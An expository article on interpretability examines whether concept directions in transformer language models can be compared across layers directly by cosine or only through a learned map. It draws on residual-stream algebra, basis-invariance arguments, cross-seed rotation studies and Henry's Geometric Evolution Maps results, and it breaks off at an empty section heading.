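# Comparing Concept Directions Across Transformer Layers, Directly or Through a Learned Map

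## What is compared when a concept has a direction at each layer?

A concept direction is a vector that represents a concept, such as formality or positive sentiment, inside a language model. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, use these vectors to detect a concept in the model's internal state or to push the model's output towards it. A language model often has several dozen layers, and a researcher can compute a vector for the same concept at each one. These vectors all have the same number of entries, so some researchers compare two of them directly by measuring the angle between them. Others hold that the entries mean different things at different layers, so a learned map must first translate one layer's vector into the other layer's terms. A direction may count as stable across layers under one method but not the other.

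### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. In the largest version of GPT-2, the model that OpenAI released in 2019, the vocabulary holds 50,257 tokens and each vector has 1,600 entries, as nostalgebraist explained in *interpreting GPT* (2020). The vector for each token position then goes through the layers in turn, 48 of them in this model. A layer has two parts. An attention block brings in information from the vectors at earlier positions, and an MLP block, a small feed-forward network, works on each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an output of the same size and adds it on. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the step from one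 layer to the next as

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l)$$

where $h_l$ is the activation, meaning the vector at layer $l$ for one token position in one text, and $F_l(h_l)$ is everything that layer $l$ adds. (The notation is a little loose, since the attention part of $F_l$ also depends on the vectors at earlier positions.) After the last layer the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score as the possible next one.

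The usual name for this running vector is the residual stream, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel. In their vocabulary a block "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the vector by its input weights, and "writes" to the stream when it adds its output. Applying the update over and over gives, for a later layer $m$,

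$$h_m = h_l + F_l(h_l) + F_{l+1}(h_{l+1}) + \dots + F_{m-1}(h_{m-1})$$

The activation at layer $m$ is the activation at layer $l$ plus whatever the layers in between have added. A layer can in effect delete something already in the stream by adding its negative. Otherwise, according to Elhage and colleagues, information stays where an earlier layer put it.

### One concept, one vector per layer

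Take formality. A researcher collects pairs of sentences, one formal ("We regret that we must postpone the meeting") and one informal ("sorry, gotta push the meeting back"). Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, works with about 250 such pairs for each of 17 concepts, with formality and sentiment among them. The researcher runs every sentence through the model and records the activation at the last token after each layer. At each layer separately, the researcher then averages the activations of the formal sentences, averages those of the informal ones, subtracts, and scales the result to length one:

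$$u_l = \frac{\bar h_l^{+} - \bar h_l^{-}}{\lVert \bar h_l^{+} - \bar h_l^{-} \rVert}$$

This is the difference-of-means direction. A model with 48 layers yields 48 of them.

Whether the label "formality" fits a vector depends on the example sentences. If the negative examples express the opposite of the concept instead of merely lacking it, the vector represents the contrast between the two, which is slightly different from what its name suggests. Henry reports this problem for moral valence, where the negative examples were morally bad and should have been morally neutral. The calculation is the same either way, and the vector may be just as steady from layer to layer.

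To compare two layers, the researcher takes the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$\cos(u_l, u_m) = \frac{u_l \cdot u_m}{\lVert u_l \rVert \, \lVert u_m \rVert}$$

A cosine of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, 0 that they are perpendicular, and −1 that they are opposite. In a space of 1,600 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so 0.3 is far above chance, even though it corresponds to an angle of more than 70 degrees. Henry reports absolute values, arguing that the sign only reflects which sentences the researcher labelled positive. That is true of a single vector, but in a comparison between layers the same labels fix the sign at both. Absolute values therefore treat a direction that flipped completely as one that did not move, as Henry acknowledges.

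The researcher uses the cosines between every pair of layers to judge where the direction is stable, concluding, for instance, that the formality direction changes a good deal in the early layers and persists from layer 20 onwards. This judgement depends on the chosen threshold and on which layers are compared. Suppose neighbouring layers always have a cosine of 0.95, which is an angle of about 18 degrees. Five such steps in the same plane can add up to about 91 degrees, so directions five layers apart can be nearly perpendicular.

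Because averaging is linear, the residual update also holds for the difference of means. Before scaling, the difference at a later layer equals the difference at the earlier layer plus the average amount the layers in between add to formal sentences, minus the average amount they add to informal ones. Suppose the stream has only two entries and the formality difference at layer 10 is (4, 0). If the next ten layers contribute (0, 3), the difference at layer 20 is (4, 3), and the cosine between the two differences is 0.8. If they contribute (0, 40), the cosine drops to about 0.1, although the original (4, 0) is still present. If they contribute (−4, 3), the cosine is 0 and the original is gone. A low cosine therefore doesn't show whether the original difference was removed or is still there alongside a larger contribution from later layers.

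As Henry points out, each layer's direction is estimated separately from the same sentences, and the change between layers is the difference between two estimates. People often call this change "rotation", which is a convenient word, but no one has directly observed a direction rotating.

### Read directions and write directions

The difference of means is a write direction: it describes how activations shift when the concept is present. The same vector can serve for steering, where a researcher adds a multiple of it to the residual stream while the model runs, in the hope that the output becomes more formal. (The name does not imply that some single block writes this vector. It sums up what all the earlier layers have contributed.)

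A read direction is a vector of weights $w$ whose dot product with an activation, $w \cdot h$, scores how strongly the concept is present. The standard example is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labeled activations. The difference of means is generally not the best read direction, which *StefanHex's Shortform* calls unintuitive. This is because a good classifier has to account for how widely the activations spread within each class, and it should put little weight on an entry that varies a lot for reasons unrelated to the concept.

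Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, make the relation precise. Write $\Delta\mu$ for the difference of means and $\Sigma$ for the covariance within the classes, which measures that spread. The linear score that best separates the classes, in the sense of the largest variance between them relative to the variance within them, then has weights proportional to

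$$w = \Sigma^{-1} \Delta\mu$$

The two directions coincide if the activations spread equally in every direction, and they come apart otherwise.

This matters for stability because the within-class spread can change with depth while the difference of means stays the same. In the earlier example of a stream with two entries, let $\Delta\mu$ be (2, 1) at both layers. At layer 10 the within-class variance is 4 in the first entry and 1 in the second, so the read direction is (0.5, 1). At layer 20 the variances are swapped, so the read direction is (2, 0.25). The write directions have a cosine of 1, but the read directions have a cosine of about 0.55. A researcher who compared probes would therefore correctly report that the direction drifts, even though another who compared differences of means would correctly report no change.

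### What "the direction is stable" can mean

Suppose someone reports that the formality direction is stable between layers 10 and 20. The simplest interpretation is that the vectors at the two layers are the same, apart from their length and some sampling noise. Direct comparison tests this by taking the cosine between the two vectors without first applying a map. It assumes that each entry of the vector at layer 10 means the same thing as the corresponding entry at layer 20.

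The report could also mean that the vector at layer 20 is linearly predictable from the one at layer 10, so that some matrix $A$ maps the earlier direction to the later one. For a single pair of vectors this is trivially true, since a rotation can map any direction to any other. The claim is therefore informative only if the matrix was obtained in some other way than by matching that pair. If a researcher fits it to activations from ordinary text, without formality labels, and it still maps the formality direction at layer 10 to the one at layer 20, the result shows something about how the two layers correspond. Sadeghi and Becker do this between different models. They fit a matrix and an offset on neutral text, then apply only the matrix to a steering direction, because a direction is a difference between two activations and the offset cancels. They note that the transfer tests what a direction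 does in the target model and leaves open whether the two representations are identical. The same caution seems right for two layers of one model.

The report could also mean that later layers use the direction in the same way. The angle between the vectors is weak evidence for this, so the researcher has to intervene by pushing the activation along the direction at layer 10, doing the same at layer 20, and comparing the effects on the output. Belrose and colleagues run a similar check on their tuned lens, a method for decoding predictions from middle layers. They ask whether a direction that is important to the lens is also important to the model, and then whether it is important "in the same way", so that a change which doubles the probability of "dog" in the lens has a similar effect on the model's output. Both questions also apply to a pair of layers. Pushing along the formality direction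 might alter the output strongly at both layers, but make the wording more formal at one and mostly make the sentences longer at the other.

One of these claims can be true when another is false. Suppose the formality difference is (4, 0) at both layer 10 and layer 20, so the vector is the same. A block just after layer 10 with input weights (1, 0) receives a difference of 4. If the only relevant block after layer 20 has input weights (0, 1), it receives a difference of 0. The residual stream carries a vector along whether or not any later block reads it, so the cosine between the two directions can be 1 even if no block after layer 20 uses the direction.

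A thought experiment by nostalgebraist gives the opposite case. A model performs the same computation as GPT-2, except that each layer first rotates the vector arbitrarily, and its other weights are adjusted to match. The rotations lose no information, but the cosine between the formality vectors at two layers could now be anything. A matrix still predicts the later vector perfectly from the earlier one, and the layers use it just as they did before. The thought experiment doesn't settle whether a network that only adds to its residual stream can behave this way, and much of the disagreement is about that question.

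### Where the disagreement came from

The thought experiment was part of an explanation for something that nostalgebraist had found surprising. GPT-2 turns its final vector into scores for the next token. The post applied the same conversion to the vectors from the middle layers, as if each of them were the last, and the resulting guesses made sense often enough to be interesting. This is the logit lens. In the notation of Belrose and colleagues it computes

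$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l) = \text{LayerNorm}[h_l]\, W_U$$

where LayerNorm is the rescaling step and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix, which is what the model itself would compute if all the remaining layers added zero. For the output to be readable, the middle layers must already use something close to the final layer's coordinates. nostalgebraist suggested a reason. Each layer computes $x + f(x)$, so leaving $x$ alone is very easy to learn, and a network built this way will usually stay in "the same basis across different layers" if nothing in training pushes it to change. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, would help too, since it favours many small changes over one big one. This was an argument about tendencies and it came with an explicit exception.

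*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage and colleagues, 2021) relied more heavily on the same idea. If all layers communicate through one stream, a researcher can multiply the output weights of an early layer by the input weights of a much later one to get "virtual weights", which measure how strongly the later layer reads what the earlier one wrote. This product only makes sense if both layers use the same coordinates. Elhage and colleagues also describe the stream as having no "privileged basis", meaning that rotating the whole stream, together with every matrix that touches it, would not change the model's behavior. Such a rotation applies to all layers at once, so it gives no reason to think that layer 10 and layer 20 use different coordinates. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) went further and interpreted the weights of every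 layer as relations between vocabulary items, again by treating each layer's hidden state as if it were the final layer's output.

Belrose and colleagues attributed part of the logit lens's trouble to "representational drift", the possibility that a model represents a feature differently at different layers. To build the tuned lens, they trained a separate affine map (a matrix plus an offset) from each layer to the last, which they described as translating from that layer's basis to the basis used by the final layer. A commenter on an online forum, drawing on a conversation with someone who had worked on the tuned lens, concluded more generally that the residual stream goes through linear transformations between layers, so the layers "aren't directly comparable". The commenter said this could undermine virtual weights and the embedding-space view, and proposed correcting these methods with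 the tuned lens's maps. However, the tuned lens probably learns only the part of the transformation that helps predict the output token, so a proper correction would also need maps that recover the input token.

The practice continued after the comment. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) take a probe direction from one layer and project the activations of all the other layers onto it. They justify this by calling the direction "a global direction in the residual streams across different layers", and cite the circuits account for the idea of a shared channel.

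The forum comment's inference from a linear map between two layers to the claim that their vectors are not comparable needs a further argument. The map concerns whether one layer can be predicted from the other, while comparability concerns their coordinates. When the difference in the two-entry stream went from (4, 0) to (4, 3), one could say that the layers rotated the vector by 37 degrees and lengthened it by a quarter, or that they kept it and added (0, 3). Both descriptions fit the same numbers, but only the first suggests that anything needs translating.

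## Do all layers of one transformer share a basis?

All layers of an ordinary transformer share a basis, because each block can only add to the residual stream and no weights rotate the stream between layers. The formality difference went from (4, 0) to (4, 3) because (0, 3) was added to it, and "rotation" only describes the result. The case for comparing directions directly across layers relies on this shared basis.

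### One change of basis for the whole model

A basis is the set of directions that the entries of a vector refer to. Changing it means multiplying every vector by an invertible matrix. Suppose a researcher rewrites a trained model in new coordinates and uses a different matrix for each layer, so that $h'_l = M_l h_l$. Substituting this into the residual update $h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l)$ gives

$$h'_{l+1} = M_{l+1}M_l^{-1}\,h'_l \;+\; M_{l+1}F_l(M_l^{-1}h'_l)$$

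The term with $F_l$ causes no trouble. The researcher can replace the block's input weights $W_{\text{in}}$ with $W_{\text{in}}M_l^{-1}$ and its output weights $W_{\text{out}}$ with $M_{l+1}W_{\text{out}}$, and the block then does the same work in the new coordinates. The term $M_{l+1}M_l^{-1}h'_l$ is the skip path, which carries the activation past the block. A real transformer has no weights there, so the rewritten model is a transformer of the same kind only if

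$$M_{l+1}M_l^{-1} = I, \quad\text{that is,}\quad M_{l+1} = M_l$$

This has to hold for every pair of neighbouring layers, so all the matrices are equal. The architecture allows one change of basis for the whole model, which also multiplies the embedding vectors by $M$ and the unembedding matrix by $M^{-1}$.

If a formality difference is (4, 0) at layer 10 and no block changes it before layer 20, it is still (4, 0) there, and the cosine between the two layers' differences is 1. Rotating the whole model by 90 degrees changes the difference to (0, 4) at both layers, so the cosine stays at 1. Rotating only layer 20 lowers the cosine to 0, but the skip path must then include a 90-degree rotation that the original model doesn't have.

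The same algebra supports the virtual weights of the 2021 circuits framework, which are products of a later layer's input weights and an earlier layer's output weights. Under a global change of basis, the product becomes $W_{\text{in}}M^{-1}MW_{\text{out}}$, and the matrices $M^{-1}$ and $M$ cancel. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) relies on the same symmetry to line up two trained models. It estimates one matrix per layer for the MLP neurons and another per layer for the attention heads, but only one orthogonal matrix for the entire residual stream. *ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026) uses the symmetry in training. It describes an optimizer that rotates gradients before applying them, and reports better performance when layers share the rotation.

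### Normalisation fixes the angles

So far $M$ can be any invertible matrix, which isn't enough to justify comparing vectors by cosine. If $M$ stretches the second entry tenfold, the perpendicular vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (1, 10) and (1, −10), whose cosine is −0.98. A cosine of exactly 1 would stay the same, because vectors that point the same way still do after any change of basis, but a cosine of 0.8 would depend on an arbitrary choice of units.

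Normalisation removes this freedom. Most current language models rescale the stream vector just before each block receives it, an arrangement known as pre-norm, and many of them do it with RMSNorm:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\text{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \text{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_i x_i^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries. After a change of basis the block receives $Mx$ divided by the size of $Mx$. The researcher has to undo $M$ with fixed weights, and this works only if $M$ changes the length of every vector by the same factor. Otherwise the correction would have to differ from token to token. The matrices that qualify are the orthogonal ones (rotations, possibly with a reflection) and multiples of them. For an orthogonal matrix $Q$,

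$$\text{RMSNorm}(Qx) = Q\,\text{RMSNorm}(x)$$

which is the property that *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running models at low numerical precision, relies on. Orthogonal matrices preserve dot products, so the cosine between a vector at layer 10 and a vector at layer 20 is the same in every permitted description of the model. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, state the same condition for vectors that they compute from a model's derivatives: a change of basis preserves their angles only if it is orthogonal up to scale.

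In practice, RMSNorm also multiplies each entry by a learned gain. A researcher can fold the gains into the input weights that follow without changing the stream or the output. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) covers the case where the gains are not folded in. When the coordinates can be distinguished by their gains, the only orthogonal changes of basis still allowed are those that reorder the coordinates and flip signs. These also preserve angles, so they do not affect direct comparison.

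LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries before rescaling. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, this singles out the all-ones direction (1, 1, …, 1), so an arbitrary rotation no longer preserves the model's output. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) solves this by rewriting LayerNorm as a mean subtraction followed by RMSNorm, a gain and an offset. It then moves the subtraction back into the embedding and the preceding block's output weights, and the gain forward into the next block's input weights. The result is an RMSNorm model with the same output, and the argument about rotations applies to it.

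In a LayerNorm model, the part of a vector along the all-ones direction doesn't affect any block's computation, so scaling that part by any factor at every layer would leave the output unchanged but change the cosines between raw vectors. For example, (5, 3, 4) and (5, 4, 3) have a cosine of 0.98. Both have a mean of 4, and subtracting it from each entry leaves (1, −1, 0) and (1, 0, −1), whose cosine is 0.5. A researcher who compares directions across the layers of a LayerNorm model should therefore subtract each vector's mean entry first, though this makes little difference if the mean component is small.

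Experiments confirm the invariance. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) reports that rotating the residual stream leaves the computation unchanged to about 14 decimal places if the projections that read the stream compensate for the rotation, and changes the function otherwise. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) multiplied a random rotation into every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream in a trained language model. The loss was about 3.02 nats, and the rotation changed it by far less than starting training from a different random seed would.

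### What a separate rotation per layer requires

Ashkboos and colleagues built the model that nostalgebraist imagined in the thought experiment, one that rotates its vector at every layer. They wanted to compress language models by deleting directions in which the activations hardly vary, which shrinks all the weight matrices. They began with the theorem that applying one rotation $Q$ throughout an RMSNorm model leaves its output unchanged, and they planned to compute a single $Q$ from the model's own activations. But they found that "the signals at different blocks of the network were not aligned", meaning that the directions of greatest variation differ from block to block.

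They therefore computed a separate rotation $Q_l$ for each block by principal component analysis, which orders directions by how much the activations vary along them. The input and output weights absorb these rotations as before. At the skip path, however, the old vector arrives in one block's coordinates and the new output in another's, so the model can't add them. Ashkboos and colleagues had to insert the matrix

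$$Q_{l-1}^{\top}Q_l$$

into every skip connection. It is the factor $M_{l+1}M_l^{-1}$ of the derivation, written for row vectors. It cannot disappear into existing weights, since there are none on that path, so the model has to carry out an extra matrix multiplication each time. They accept the cost because deleting directions shrinks these matrices as well. At 25 percent slicing, the perplexity of LLaMA-2 70B on a standard text collection rose from 3.32 to 4.60 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better).

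Ashkboos and colleagues compared principal directions computed in the model's common coordinates, so the misaligned signals aren't evidence that the layers use different bases. The directions differed because the activations are distributed differently at different depths. This representational drift can be observed directly only because the coordinates are shared. In the rotated model, a direct cosine between two layers would be meaningless until someone undid the known rotations. The bare skip path justifies direct comparison, and not every model called a transformer has one.

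### Shared and privileged bases

A "privileged basis" is one whose individual coordinates are special, which is a separate matter from whether layers share a basis. If the basis of the residual stream were arbitrary, a feature would normally spread over all $d$ coordinates, with roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length in each. Tim Dettmers had found that large transformers instead have a few coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than any other. In 2023, Elhage and colleagues tried to explain why these outliers line up with single coordinates. In their 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer exceeded 6 in absolute value at some point in a test batch.

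They measured the effect with kurtosis, which describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are. The entries of a vector in a random direction behave like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The entries of real activations had a kurtosis well above 3, which dropped to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

LayerNorm was a possible cause of the heavy tails, since it treats coordinates individually. But when Elhage and colleagues trained a model with an RMSNorm that has a single gain for all coordinates, the tails were at least as heavy. Rounding error was another possible cause, so they trained two models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks. One model used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different one for each read and each write. Both learned as well as the baseline. In the model with one rotation, the heavy tails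 appeared in the coordinates in which the blocks compute, while the stream had a kurtosis of about 3. In the model with independent rotations, the heavy tails almost vanished.

That left the Adam optimizer as the most likely explanation. Adam scales the training update of each weight separately, so its updates depend on the coordinates in which the model stores its weights. Elhage and colleagues draw this conclusion only provisionally, because they ruled out the alternatives but did not test the optimizer itself.

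In the model with independent rotations, each block computes in a basis unrelated to the others. Vectors from its residual stream are still directly comparable across layers, because the skip path is a plain copy and the rotations sit between the stream and the blocks, where learned weights can absorb them.

Layers can thus share a basis that is not privileged. Rotating an entire trained model removes the special coordinates but leaves every cosine between layers unchanged. An outlier coordinate that varies with formality may still dominate the difference of means at every layer, making the direction look more stable across layers than its other entries would suggest. An outlier that is equally large in formal and informal sentences cancels when the means are subtracted.

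### Separately trained models

No skip path connects two models, so the argument gives no reason to expect two training runs to end up in the same coordinates. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) considered whether they might anyway, because a residual stream could keep a network close to the basis of its input embedding. Its experiments on image models gave little support to the idea. Dar and colleagues expressed the parameters of BERT models trained from different random seeds as scores over the shared vocabulary, and found that the models' layers then matched well. Without that step, the matching looked random.

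*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) makes the much stronger claim that the coordinates of two such models differ by a rotation indistinguishable from a random one. The main evidence comes from nine versions, each trained from a different seed, of Pythia-70m, a language model with six layers and 512 coordinates. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream of one version. The autoencoder is a small network whose encoder detects features in an activation and whose decoder rebuilds the activation as a sum of feature vectors. McCann then applied it to the other versions at seven points in the stream and measured the explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the mean.

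| Models | Without a rotation | After fitting a rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Nine Pythia-70m seeds | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Five independently trained toy models | −1.53 to −0.58 | 0.965 to 0.987 |

The Pythia scores without a rotation were negative from layer 2 onwards, so the transferred autoencoder did worse than predicting a constant. The toy models have two layers and about 104,000 parameters, and they track the nesting of brackets. Murphy and Brostow also find that rotations between language models recover 92 percent of the steering effect of an unconstrained linear map.

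That a rotation aligns the models well is therefore credible. The evidence that it is random is weaker. McCann measures how far the fitted rotation $R$ is from the identity:

$$\lVert R - I\rVert_F^2 = 2d - 2\,\text{tr}(R)$$

The average distance was 31.99, and a random rotation in 512 dimensions gives about $\sqrt{2 \cdot 512} = 32$. By the formula, this only shows that the diagonal entries of $R$ sum to nearly zero. McCann also compared the eigenvalues of $R$ with those of random rotations and found no detectable difference. But a matrix that isn't random can also have a distance of 32 and evenly spaced eigenvalues. One example moves every coordinate one place along and the last to the front. McCann checked that $R$ is not close to a reordering of coordinates, but that doesn't exclude other orderly matrices, such as the same shift written in a different basis, which has the same eigenvalues.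 In a companion post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann says the randomness claim most needs scrutiny.

Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. When each version has its own autoencoder, the best-matching feature vectors of two versions have an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. With 4,096 random vectors in 512 dimensions, the best match for a given vector would usually have a cosine below 0.2. McCann explains this by saying that the decoders match while the encoders read from a rotated frame. But a decoder has to rebuild activations in its own model's coordinates, so it should rotate too. Perhaps the autoencoders started from the same initial values and many of their feature vectors barely moved, but the paper doesn't test this.

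If two models were exact rotations of each other, the skip path would force the same rotation at every layer. McCann fits a new rotation at each of the seven points, so the scores don't show whether a single rotation would work for all of them. Fitting one rotation to all seven points would be the most useful experiment for testing whether layers share a basis.

McCann also transferred concept directions, using difference-of-means vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers from layer 3 of one Pythia version. When added to the other versions without rotation, these vectors disturbed the output 1.8 to 10 times as much as in the version they came from. McCann calls this inverted transfer, but the measure has no sign, so it shows that the output was disrupted, not that the concept was reversed. Coordinates can also shift within a single training run. An autoencoder from an early checkpoint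 of one version scored −0.86 on the final checkpoint at layer 3, and 0.73 after a fitted rotation. McCann stresses that this is one pair of checkpoints at one layer. All of these models are small, and nobody has repeated the study on models with ten billion parameters or more.

### Designs that alter the skip path

BERT and the original transformer normalise after the addition (post-norm), so the skip path itself runs through the normalisation:

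$$h_{l+1} = \text{Norm}(h_l + F_l(h_l))$$

If the normalisation only changes the length of the vector, it preserves directions. The proof by Ashkboos and colleagues covers this case, since the forward pass they analyse normalises the sum. Learned gains, however, can change directions. In a pre-norm model they multiply only the input to each block, but in a post-norm model they also multiply the stream passed to the next layer. Suppose the stream has two entries, with gains of 1 and 2 at every layer. If an early block writes the vector (1, 1) and no later block changes it, after five layers it points along (1, 32), and its cosine with the original is 0.73. The coordinates still correspond from layer to layer, even though the vector's direction has changed. A researcher could correct for this by multiplying the earlier vector by the known gains before taking the cosine.

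The rule of one change of basis per model also holds for post-norm models. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) examines BERT models from different seeds and allows only reorderings of coordinates. The repeated additions tie the whole residual stream to a single reordering, so using a separate one at each place breaks the model. When the paper's method averaged the stream weights of two models, the loss at its worst point rose by 9.38 with separate reorderings, 7.34 to 7.58 with a single reordering, and 4.95 with none. The seeds may still have different bases, because no reordering can match models that differ by a general rotation.

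Hyper-connections depart further from the single stream, replacing it with several parallel copies and mixing them between layers with learned weights. In the simplest version, each weight is one number that multiplies a whole copy. Mixing then never moves anything from one coordinate to another, so all the copies at all layers still share one basis. But one could recombine the copies differently at layer 20, adjust the mixing weights on either side, and get the same output. The cosine between a concept's vectors in the second copy at layers 10 and 20 therefore has no definite meaning. It would make more sense to compare the spaces that the concept's vectors span across all the copies.

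### What a shared basis does not guarantee

The skip path copies each vector exactly to the next layer, but the block there can overwrite it. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of ways to program transformers by hand, includes a recipe for cancelling the residual connection. An MLP that computes $f(x) - x$ makes the layer output $f(x)$ instead of $x + f(x)$. With this recipe, a block could imitate a rotation $R$ of the entire stream by adding $(R - I)h$ to each vector $h$.

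This is the best defence of layer-specific bases, and it shows that the algebra alone can't rule out a model that behaves as if it had them. But a random rotation in a high-dimensional space makes a vector nearly perpendicular to the original, so the block would have to add something about 1.4 times as long as the stream vector for every token at every layer. The construction also leaves out normalisation. In a pre-norm model the block receives only the direction of the stream vector, so it could cancel that vector exactly only if all stream vectors had the same length.

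Trained models overwrite parts of the stream. Guda took the few directions in which the stream varies most between prompts, excluding the direction of the predicted token. Rotating the activation within those directions once, at an early layer, moved that part of the vector by more than 90 degrees. In the models that use all their weights for every token, it was back within about a degree of its original orientation by the second-to-last layer. If the later blocks had not changed the stream, the skip path would have carried the rotated version to the end.

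Layers also tend to write in different directions, even though they share coordinates. *Loop-μP* (2026) measured the cosines between different layers' additions to the stream in a trained 48-layer model. They were low overall, and only nearby layers aligned. When a model ran the same layers several times, the additions from different passes stayed positively aligned, except for the final pass. In an ordinary model, then, what layer 30 adds to the formality difference may point in a quite different direction from what layer 10 added. Whether the total still points the same way depends on the size of the later additions, which the architecture doesn't determine.

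## What do direct comparisons between layers find?

Direct comparisons usually find that a concept direction changes a lot with depth. Directions in neighbouring layers are fairly similar, but the similarity fades within a few layers, and directions in distant layers can be nearly perpendicular. Most of the evidence comes from two 2026 studies, one covering many concepts and models and the other following a single concept closely. Individual features found by sparse autoencoders seem to persist across more layers.

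### Geometric Evolution Maps

Henry compared the directions of 17 concepts in 29 language models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, for 493 model-concept combinations. The concepts range from negation and plurality to deception and urgency. Language models wrote the roughly 250 pairs of passages for each concept, and Henry acknowledges that the directions could therefore partly reflect how language models tend to express a contrast.

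Henry doesn't compare every layer with every other. The method first divides the model's depth into regions, using a score for how well each layer separates the two classes of passages:

$$S_l = \frac{\lVert \bar h_l^{+} - \bar h_l^{-} \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{tr}\,\Sigma_l^{+} + \text{tr}\,\Sigma_l^{-}\right)}}$$

The score divides the distance between the class means by the typical spread within a class. It rises and falls with depth, and Henry places region boundaries at the low points between peaks. A concept has 2.21 regions on average. A Geometric Evolution Map records the concept's directions across one region, and its main summary is the absolute cosine between the directions at the region's first and last layers.

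This cosine averages 0.285, an angle of about 73 degrees. It is below 0.5 for 91.5 percent of the combinations and below 0.1 for 15.4 percent. Two random directions in these models would have an average absolute cosine between 0.01 and 0.04, depending on the model's width, so the exit direction usually keeps some resemblance to the entry direction, though not much. The average varies widely between models:

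| Model | Parameters | Layers | Mean entry–exit cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 12 | 0.103 |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 24 | 0.104 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 32 | 0.205 |
| Pythia-12b | 12 billion | 36 | 0.237 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 36 | 0.325 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14 billion | 48 | 0.326 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 billion | 36 | 0.489 |

GPT-2 has the lowest value of all 29 models and Qwen2.5-3B the highest. Model size doesn't explain the order. Formality and credibility changed least among the concepts.

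Even a direction that never changed would score slightly below 1, because each estimate contains sampling noise. To measure this noise, Henry split each concept's pairs in half, computed a direction from each half at the same layer, and took their cosine. The cosine averaged 0.970 across seven models, so noise of this size can't explain a drop to 0.285.

However, Henry measured this floor only at the layer where the classes separate best, which is where the direction is easiest to estimate. Estimates of the direction are noisier at the entry to a region. If the errors at the two layers were independent, noise would multiply the cosine by roughly the square root of the product of the two layers' split-half cosines. An unchanged direction would then give a cosine of 0.285 only if the split-half cosine at the entry layer were about 0.08, which would make the estimate there almost pure noise.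 That seems unlikely as an average, but it may hold for some regions. The regions cover the whole depth of the model, so each concept's first region begins at the first layer, where the model has done very little processing. This applies to 493 of the 1,091 regions, one per combination. In 113 of the 493 combinations, that region is the only one, so the entry–exit cosine compares the first layer with the last.

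Only Gemma-2-2b failed the noise check. Its two halves agreed at only 0.760, and Henry estimates that it would need roughly 15 times as many pairs as GPT-2 to give equally steady directions. Its entry–exit cosine of 0.372 therefore understates how stable its directions are.

The average also depends on where the boundaries fall. Wide regions leave more room for change, and the correlation between a region's width and its entry–exit cosine is −0.53. Dividing the same models into narrower regions would therefore make the directions appear more stable. The largest change between neighbouring layers is more robust because it hardly depends on width (r = −0.07). Henry measures it as one minus the absolute cosine and finds an average of 0.380, so at its fastest a direction typically turns by about 52 degrees in a single layer. Using absolute values makes the directions look steadier than they are,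 because it can only raise an average. The signed entry–exit cosines would average 0.285 or less.

Henry also measured the cosine between the direction at a region's last layer and the direction one layer later. It averages 0.906 across all regions, but 493 of them end at the model's last layer, where the calculation compares a vector with itself and gives exactly 1. The other 598 average 0.828, and about half exceed 0.85. The cosine rises from 0.814 at a concept's shallowest boundary to 0.905 at its fourth, so directions change less per layer later in the model.

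Henry claimed in the first version of the paper, from May 2026, that a direction stays stable once it has settled, but withdrew the claim in the second version, from August, because the measurement covers only a single step. A further test also counts against treating the region boundaries as special. Henry deleted the concept direction from the activations, either at the boundary layers or at other layers of similar depth, and checked how well the final layer still separated the classes. Deleting at the boundaries worked better in 53.3 percent of the combinations, which is indistinguishable from chance.

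All of these results come from a preprint by one independent researcher, Henry, who lists corrections made to some of the numbers between versions. The entry–exit cosine rose from 0.233 to 0.285 when Henry made the averaging consistent, and the one-step cosine fell from 0.942 to 0.828, largely because the later version excludes comparisons of the last layer with itself.

Henry doesn't fit an alignment map between layers, and mentions the tuned lens only as related work. The results are good evidence that the vectors change across layers, but they don't show how well a matrix fitted to ordinary text would predict the exit direction from the entry direction.

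### How quickly the similarity fades

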